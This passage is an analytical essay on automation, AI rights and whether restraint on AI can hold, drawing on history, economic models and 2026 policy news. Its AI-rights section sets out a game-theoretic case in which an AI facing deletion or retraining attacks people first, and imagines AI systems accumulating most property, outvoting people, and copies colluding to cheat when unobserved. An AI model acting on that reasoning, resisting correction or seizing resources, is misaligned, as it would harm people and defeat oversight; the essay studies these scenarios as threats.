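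Assadi cites some Indian royal houses that kept their lands under British rule as evidence that conquerors often leave property alone. After independence, India's princes gave up their states in return for tax-free payments, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed, but Parliament amended the constitution in 1971 to abolish the payments. The princes were few and rich, so voters had little reason to go on paying them. A basic income that every voter received would have many more defenders, as long as votes still counted.

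The Cherokee lost far more. Treaties with the United States recognised their land, and many had taken up settled farming, as American officials urged. By the late 1820s they could no longer get help from Britain or Spain, so they had lost much of their military importance. The state of Georgia annulled their laws, barred them from testifying against white people, and gave away their land by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

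Assadi argues that this was a mistake even for the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the wars that followed were costly. He may be right, but those risks didn't stop the United States. Hanson's argument relies on the strong and the weak sharing one legal system. Georgia had put the Cherokee under separate rules, so white Georgians could take Cherokee land without making their own less secure.

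Full legal title did not always protect owners either. From 1887, Congress divided many reservations into private plots, which owners could eventually sell, and opened much of the rest to settlers. Native Americans' land shrank from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, partly because owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. These losses support Korinek and Stiglitz's idea of stopping people from selling their land to machines.

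The aristocrats shared courts, schools and often families with the people who replaced them. They lost their dominance but mostly lived well. The Cherokee had no such ties to protect them. Hanson's advice to integrate robots into society fits this contrast, but even a well-integrated group can lose most of its share.

### Giving AI systems rights of their own

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over harm done to them, as companies can. These rights are meant to give the systems a reason to keep the peace. The argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. It covers AI whose goals differ somewhat from people's and that is powerful enough to make a conflict dangerous for both sides. Salib says on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2025, episode 44) that it doesn't apply to AI too weak to resist being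 switched off, or to AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from people.

The law now treats AI systems as property. If a company finds that its AI has the wrong goals, the company can delete or retrain it with the state's support. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with hypothetical numbers for what each side would get.

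| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race to automate in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because a side that broke the treaty and won the war would leave no court able to punish it.

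Banning companies from deleting AI systems would also not be enough. People could still make the AI work for them, and would have to give it some of the value of that work to keep it from attacking. This can succeed with the numbers above. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000, leaving them no more than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. The AI would also doubt that people would keep honoring a promise to give up so much.

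Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A company might give an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine design. If either side cheated, the other could sue, and the stakes would be small enough for an ordinary court. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals, more than it could have won by attacking. Peace is then the best choice for a side that expects the other to keep the peace, but a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, as a sign of good faith.

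The calculation leaves out impatience. If an AI valued each deal 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000 to it, and attacking would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed for trade to outweigh an attack, but in their example that is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. The yearly gains from trade have to be large compared with what an attack would seize. If trading with people earned AI systems $1 trillion a year and an attack would bring them $100 trillion, trade would be worth more only if they discounted the future by less than 1% a year. At higher rates, fear of losing, or of destroying what they wanted to seize, would have to deter them.

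Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they say fails if AI is short of energy. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do use energy, so an AI short of energy would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let them starve rather than hire them. Salib and Goldstein hope a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage first, perhaps with fusion.

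### Would AI owners end up with nearly everything?

An AI that can own property can also accumulate it. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asks whether AGI systems would soon own everything. A co-author replies that they might own almost everything, but people could still be immensely wealthy because total wealth would be so large. He compares people to South Koreans, who grew rich by trading with a much richer United States. The reader answers that America can't produce new workers on demand, whereas AI systems could copy themselves for any job.

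People would then be rich but have little influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They could also run short of land, since economic growth can't create more of it.

Peace might also require people to accept a small share. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between people and AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war, and people could keep at most 28% without giving it a reason to fight. Even if rights prevented a war, people's share could still shrink as AI grew stronger.

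Salib and Goldstein would limit this by refusing AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. They argue that AI with property is easier to regulate because a court can fine it, whereas an AI that expects to be deleted anyway has nothing to lose. Kulveit and colleagues instead recommend restricting AI ownership of property in order to slow gradual disempowerment. The better choice depends on whether people could control such AI without its cooperation. If they could, giving it property would needlessly create a rival.

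Political rights for AI would be riskier still. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They become the main producers and consumers, and then outnumber people at elections. Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AI should vote, but note that foreign companies can own property and enforce contracts without a vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies through which AI systems could act, and relies on people keeping the power to vote and regulate AI. That seems essential, because if every copy of an AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win.

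### What evidence would favour each side?

Government budgets could provide some of the earliest evidence for or against the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. They expect the share from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% across OECD countries in 2022, to rise as the curse takes hold. But Norway's government relies heavily on one industry and still looks after its people, so spending would be better evidence than sources of revenue. If taxes on work fell from half of a country's revenue to a fifth while total revenue grew, cuts to schools and pensions would support the intelligence curse, while continued improvements to them would count against it.

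Hanson's view would gain support if AI agents working for rival companies settled disputes in the same courts as people. It would lose support if companies moved machine-to-machine trade into private systems that ordinary people couldn't use. Machines could then weaken the law that protects people, without endangering their own deals.

Researchers could test Salib and Goldstein's proposal on a small scale by giving AI agents money to spend on their own goals. The results would support the proposal if agents with something to lose broke fewer agreements than agents that expected deletion, especially when they believed nobody was watching. The results would count against it if copies of an AI regularly worked together to cheat people. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because an AI that can't yet win a conflict has a strong reason to keep its promises.

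## Can restraint hold when others keep automating?

Those who comply with limits on what machines may do usually give something up, and anyone who ignores the limits can gain at their expense. Many people conclude that resisting automation is futile. They reason that a firm that keeps its workers will lose customers to one that doesn't, and that a country that holds back will fall behind its rivals.

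Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Ten years later, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

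These cases suggest that nobody can keep an idea secret for long, but building an advanced AI model also takes thousands of expensive chips, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Barnett and colleagues' better argument is that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. AI could raise productivity in almost every activity, so any country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

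Their claim combines three predictions:

- **Between firms:** a company that holds back will lose to competitors that automate.
- **Between countries:** a country that makes all its companies hold back will lose to countries that don't.
- **Over time:** even if every country holds back, the agreement will eventually collapse.

Any of these could be wrong even if the others are right. A national law, for example, can bind every firm in a country and still fail because of foreign competition.

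### When only some firms hold back

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, firms automate more than is good for them because each bears only part of the loss in demand it causes. With the numbers used earlier, five firms automate 63% of their tasks if each decides alone, and 35% if they decide together. If only three make a pact, those three automate 49% and the other two stay at 63%. The table shows each firm's gain per task, compared with no automation, as a percentage of the wage.

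| | Firms in the pact | Firms outside it |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | | +2.2 |
| Pact of three | +3.2 | +5.1 |
| Pact of all five | +6.1 | |

In this model, the three firms do better with their pact than without it, even though two rivals refuse to join. But the pact is fragile, because the outsiders gain most and a member that secretly went back to 63% automation would earn 4.2 instead of 3.2 while the others kept to the pact. Once that member had paid for its machines, no later punishment could undo the automation.

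The model also assumes that firms share customers equally. But if AI lets firms produce more as well as cut costs, a firm that holds back also loses customers, as Barnett and colleagues expect. A voluntary pact is then even harder to keep, and only a law that binds every competitor is likely to work.

### Banning child labour and banning robots

Governments have passed such laws before, and those laws eventually got young children out of factories. But as Wood argues on his blog dw2, the economy had less and less use for child labour, whereas robots become more profitable every year.

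Suppose a ban on child labour costs a mill owner £10 a year per child at first, but only £2 after ten years because new machines need fewer child workers. The owner has less reason to fight the law as time passes. A ban on robots might cost a firm $5,000 per job this year and $30,000 in ten years, which would give the firm more reason to fight it. The firm's customers would also want the ban lifted, because it would keep prices high.

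Wood's contrast is convincing, but it leaves out enforcement. British laws of 1802 and 1819 limited children's work in mills but had little effect because hardly anyone checked whether mills complied. The Factory Act of 1833 worked better, partly because it created professional inspectors. Falling demand for child labour made the law cheaper to obey, but inspectors still had to catch the mill owners who broke it.

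### Technologies that people have restrained

In other cases too, restraint has generally lasted when people gave up little by holding back, or when others could easily see who was cheating.

| Technology | What people gave up | How visible cheating is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Little that would pay off soon | Hard to see in a private laboratory | No confirmed birth of a cloned human |
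| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Fairly little, once substitutes existed | Instruments can detect the chemicals in the air | Almost complete phase-out |
| Supersonic airliners | A few hours per trip, at high fares | Everyone below hears the sonic boom | No regular passenger service since 2003 |
| Poison gas | Little, since the enemy could retaliate | Obvious on a battlefield | Little battlefield use in Europe in the Second World War |
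| Biological weapons | Possibly a large military advantage | Hard to tell from medical research | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly broke it |
| Nuclear weapons | A huge military advantage | Production plants and tests are hard to hide | Nine countries have them |

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample. They reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and that any competitive advantage would take decades or centuries to arrive. That is reasonable, since even a highly gifted clone would have to grow up before providing any advantage. But the reply also makes their claim hard to test, because whenever people give up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say it wasn't useful enough.

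The most encouraging precedent for a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and poorer countries got extra time and money. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Compliance with a treaty on automation would be harder to monitor, because no instrument can detect automated bookkeeping from another continent.

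Supersonic airliners are a weaker precedent, because restraint was only part of the reason they disappeared. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, but Concorde also burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, after developers had made progress on quieter supersonic flight. People who accept a limit while they have little to gain from a technology may abandon it when the technology improves.

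Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides. Barnett and colleagues cite them as proof that people can't restrain a technology that has no substitute. Yet in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Restraint greatly slowed their spread, but it didn't make the leading powers give them up. Similar restraint on automation would help workers much less, because nine highly automated countries could sell cheap goods and services to everyone else.

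AI offers larger economic gains than anything else in the table. How easy it is to detect cheating depends on what a treaty limits. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, whose construction and power use are hard to hide, but using a finished model to replace a clerk looks like ordinary office computing. A treaty on training therefore has a much better chance of holding than one on automation in general.

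### If one country taxes automation

Suppose an insurer can pay $5 for a person to answer a customer's call or $1 for an AI to do it. To protect the jobs, the government taxes each call answered by AI $4.50. The insurer then moves its AI abroad, which adds 20 cents to the cost of a call. The country loses the jobs anyway and collects no tax.

| Cost per call | No tax | Tax at home only | Tax and border charge |
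|---|---|---|---|
| Person at home | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| AI at home | $1.00 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| AI abroad | $1.20 | $1.20 | $5.70 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this danger and suggest international coordination or border charges like those in climate policy. The European Union, for example, charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement. Such a charge would be harder to apply to customer support, because phone calls don't pass through customs and an invoice doesn't show whether a person or a machine did the work. A government could instead collect the charge from the insurer, which already keeps records for tax. The insurer would pay the full rate unless it could show that people had answered the calls.

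Border charges protect only sales at home. A call centre serving foreign customers would still have to compete at $5 against rivals charging $1.20. The government could exempt exports from the tax, but the centre would then automate that work. Other countries might also treat the charge as a tariff and retaliate.

Much work can't move abroad, though. A primary school in Lisbon doesn't compete with one in Seoul. Suppose reserving teaching and nursing for people made a country's output 4% lower than it would otherwise be. If the economy was growing by 10% a year, the country would be only about five months behind. The loss would be larger if AI teachers and nurses were also much better than human ones, but a country could survive it. Barnett and colleagues are much more persuasive about a country that refuses AI altogether than about one that keeps it out of a few local services.

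A treaty could set the same tax everywhere and make border charges unnecessary. But almost every country with good internet access would have to join, since call centres could move to any that didn't. An agreement on training the most powerful models could start with just the United States and China.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. At a White House summit in September 2026, President Xi Jinping called for safeguards while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold a "Super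 Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

Trump's public position had softened by the time he met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. He said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. In its official account, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was unimpressed by either statement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. The same week, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said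 American developers had to keep their lead.

An incident hotline and shared testing methods could help build the trust needed for a stronger agreement. But nothing the leaders announced limits how powerful AI may become or how many jobs it may replace. "Human control" could also mean one person supervising machines that have replaced a thousand others. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready to slow down but still see plenty to discuss.

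Beijing has its own reasons to be cautious about AI safety talks. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. She recommends a modest goal for each side, to understand what the other fears and what it is doing about those fears.

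### Models that anyone can download

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run those models without the developer's permission. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China is using such open models to win over other countries.

Downloadable Chinese models make a slowdown by American developers less effective at protecting jobs. If American developers stopped selling AI to insurers, an insurer could still automate its claims department with a Chinese model. Even a treaty with China couldn't remove the copies that companies already have. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar failure in the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years because the software had spread over the internet.

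A treaty could still limit future models, and some Chinese companies have become more careful about what they release. Thorbecke notes that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model, Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept its more powerful model closed. These precautions address misuse and loss of control, but they may not stop a model from doing jobs such as bookkeeping very well.

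### AI companies that would slow down together

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The statement calls for the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

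OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can pause alone for a short time, but its rivals could overtake it during a long pause. Lawfare reports that Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

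That offer can work without trust, but only if compliance can be checked and the law allows companies to agree. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, arguing that rivals who agree to slow down are breaking antitrust law and giving customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

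The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, the Associated Press reported.

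Publicly agreeing with an essay may not be an illegal deal, but the lawsuit could still discourage companies from actually agreeing to slow down. If the subscribers are right, a company can legally slow down alone, at the risk of losing its lead, but companies can't legally agree to slow down together. A government requirement would avoid this problem because it would bind every developer in the country without a private deal. It would also stop executives from deciding among themselves how fast a whole industry should move.

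Slowing AI development wouldn't by itself stop automation. Businesses haven't yet made full use of existing models, so they could keep replacing people for years. A slowdown would mainly limit how much more work machines could take over later.

### How long could an agreement last?

Every agreement has to survive elections, new inventions and changes in public mood. If a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but an 8% chance of lasting fifty. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of lasting fifty years rises to 61%, but the chance of lasting a thousand is about one in 23,000. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban on dangerous AI to last for thousands of years, which would require a yearly risk of collapse far below 1%.

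The yearly risk may also rise. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a ban on using AI would get harder to sustain as research continued. Better algorithms could let a smaller data centre train a dangerous model, which would make cheating harder to detect.

Barnett and colleagues may well be right that restraint only delays automation, but they are too quick to treat a delay as worthless. Like the delay that farm labourers won in 1830, it could last long enough for older workers to retire. It could also give a government time to build a public wealth fund, or researchers time to make AI safer. People who want time to adapt need restraint to last only until they are ready, not indefinitely as a permanent ban would require.

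### Resist early, or wait for a shock?

Opponents of automation also disagree about when to act. Some want people to resist while employers and governments still need them. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles warns that if AI replaces almost all human work, people may lose the power to control the resources they need to survive.

Strikes are likely to lose their force first. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a study of how digital technology helps employers weaken unions, describes how universities keep course materials, grades and attendance records on central servers. If a teacher goes on strike, an administrator can quickly give someone else access to these records, most of which the teacher could have withheld when they were on paper. The study found no evidence that the university it examined had used AI to replace strikers, but it suggests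 that most employers who could do this would probably do it long before a walkout.

Taxes and votes may remain effective longer than unions' bargaining power. An automation tax would raise more as machines take over, but the companies paying it would also have more money for lobbying. People keep their votes when they lose their jobs, though a government that no longer needs their work or taxes may find it easier to ignore them. Unions therefore have the strongest case for acting early. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that companies can't easily reverse their investments in AI, so a late tax will do little about machines they have already bought.

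Sterri and Skjelbred believe that people won't unite against AI until losses are large and sudden. If they are right, an early campaign might win only weak rules and use up public patience. But they accept that a well-founded expectation of mass job losses could be enough to unite people, who might then mobilise before most of the damage happens.

There is some evidence that people can act against automation before it takes their jobs. East Coast dockworkers went on strike in 2024 while they still did most of the work, and New York paused large data centres without waiting for mass unemployment. But the dockworkers already had a powerful union, and people can see a data centre being built near their homes. Office workers who have never met may find it much harder to organise against a future loss.

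People who favour acting early would prioritise winning union contracts, automation taxes and shares in AI companies now, while withholding labour still gives workers leverage. They would also want the United States and China to start working out how to verify limits on training, since that could take years. Those who expect a late backlash would meanwhile build alliances and draft laws, to be ready when public anger makes a ban possible. They could do this without making workers' losses worse, which Sterri and Skjelbred suggest they might do.

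A conditional law could combine the two approaches. A legislature could vote now for an automation tax that starts only if the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs falls from about 80% to below 75%. The law would pass while voters still had influence, and it would cost businesses little unless employment fell that far. A later government could repeal it, but would have to do so openly, just as people were losing their jobs.
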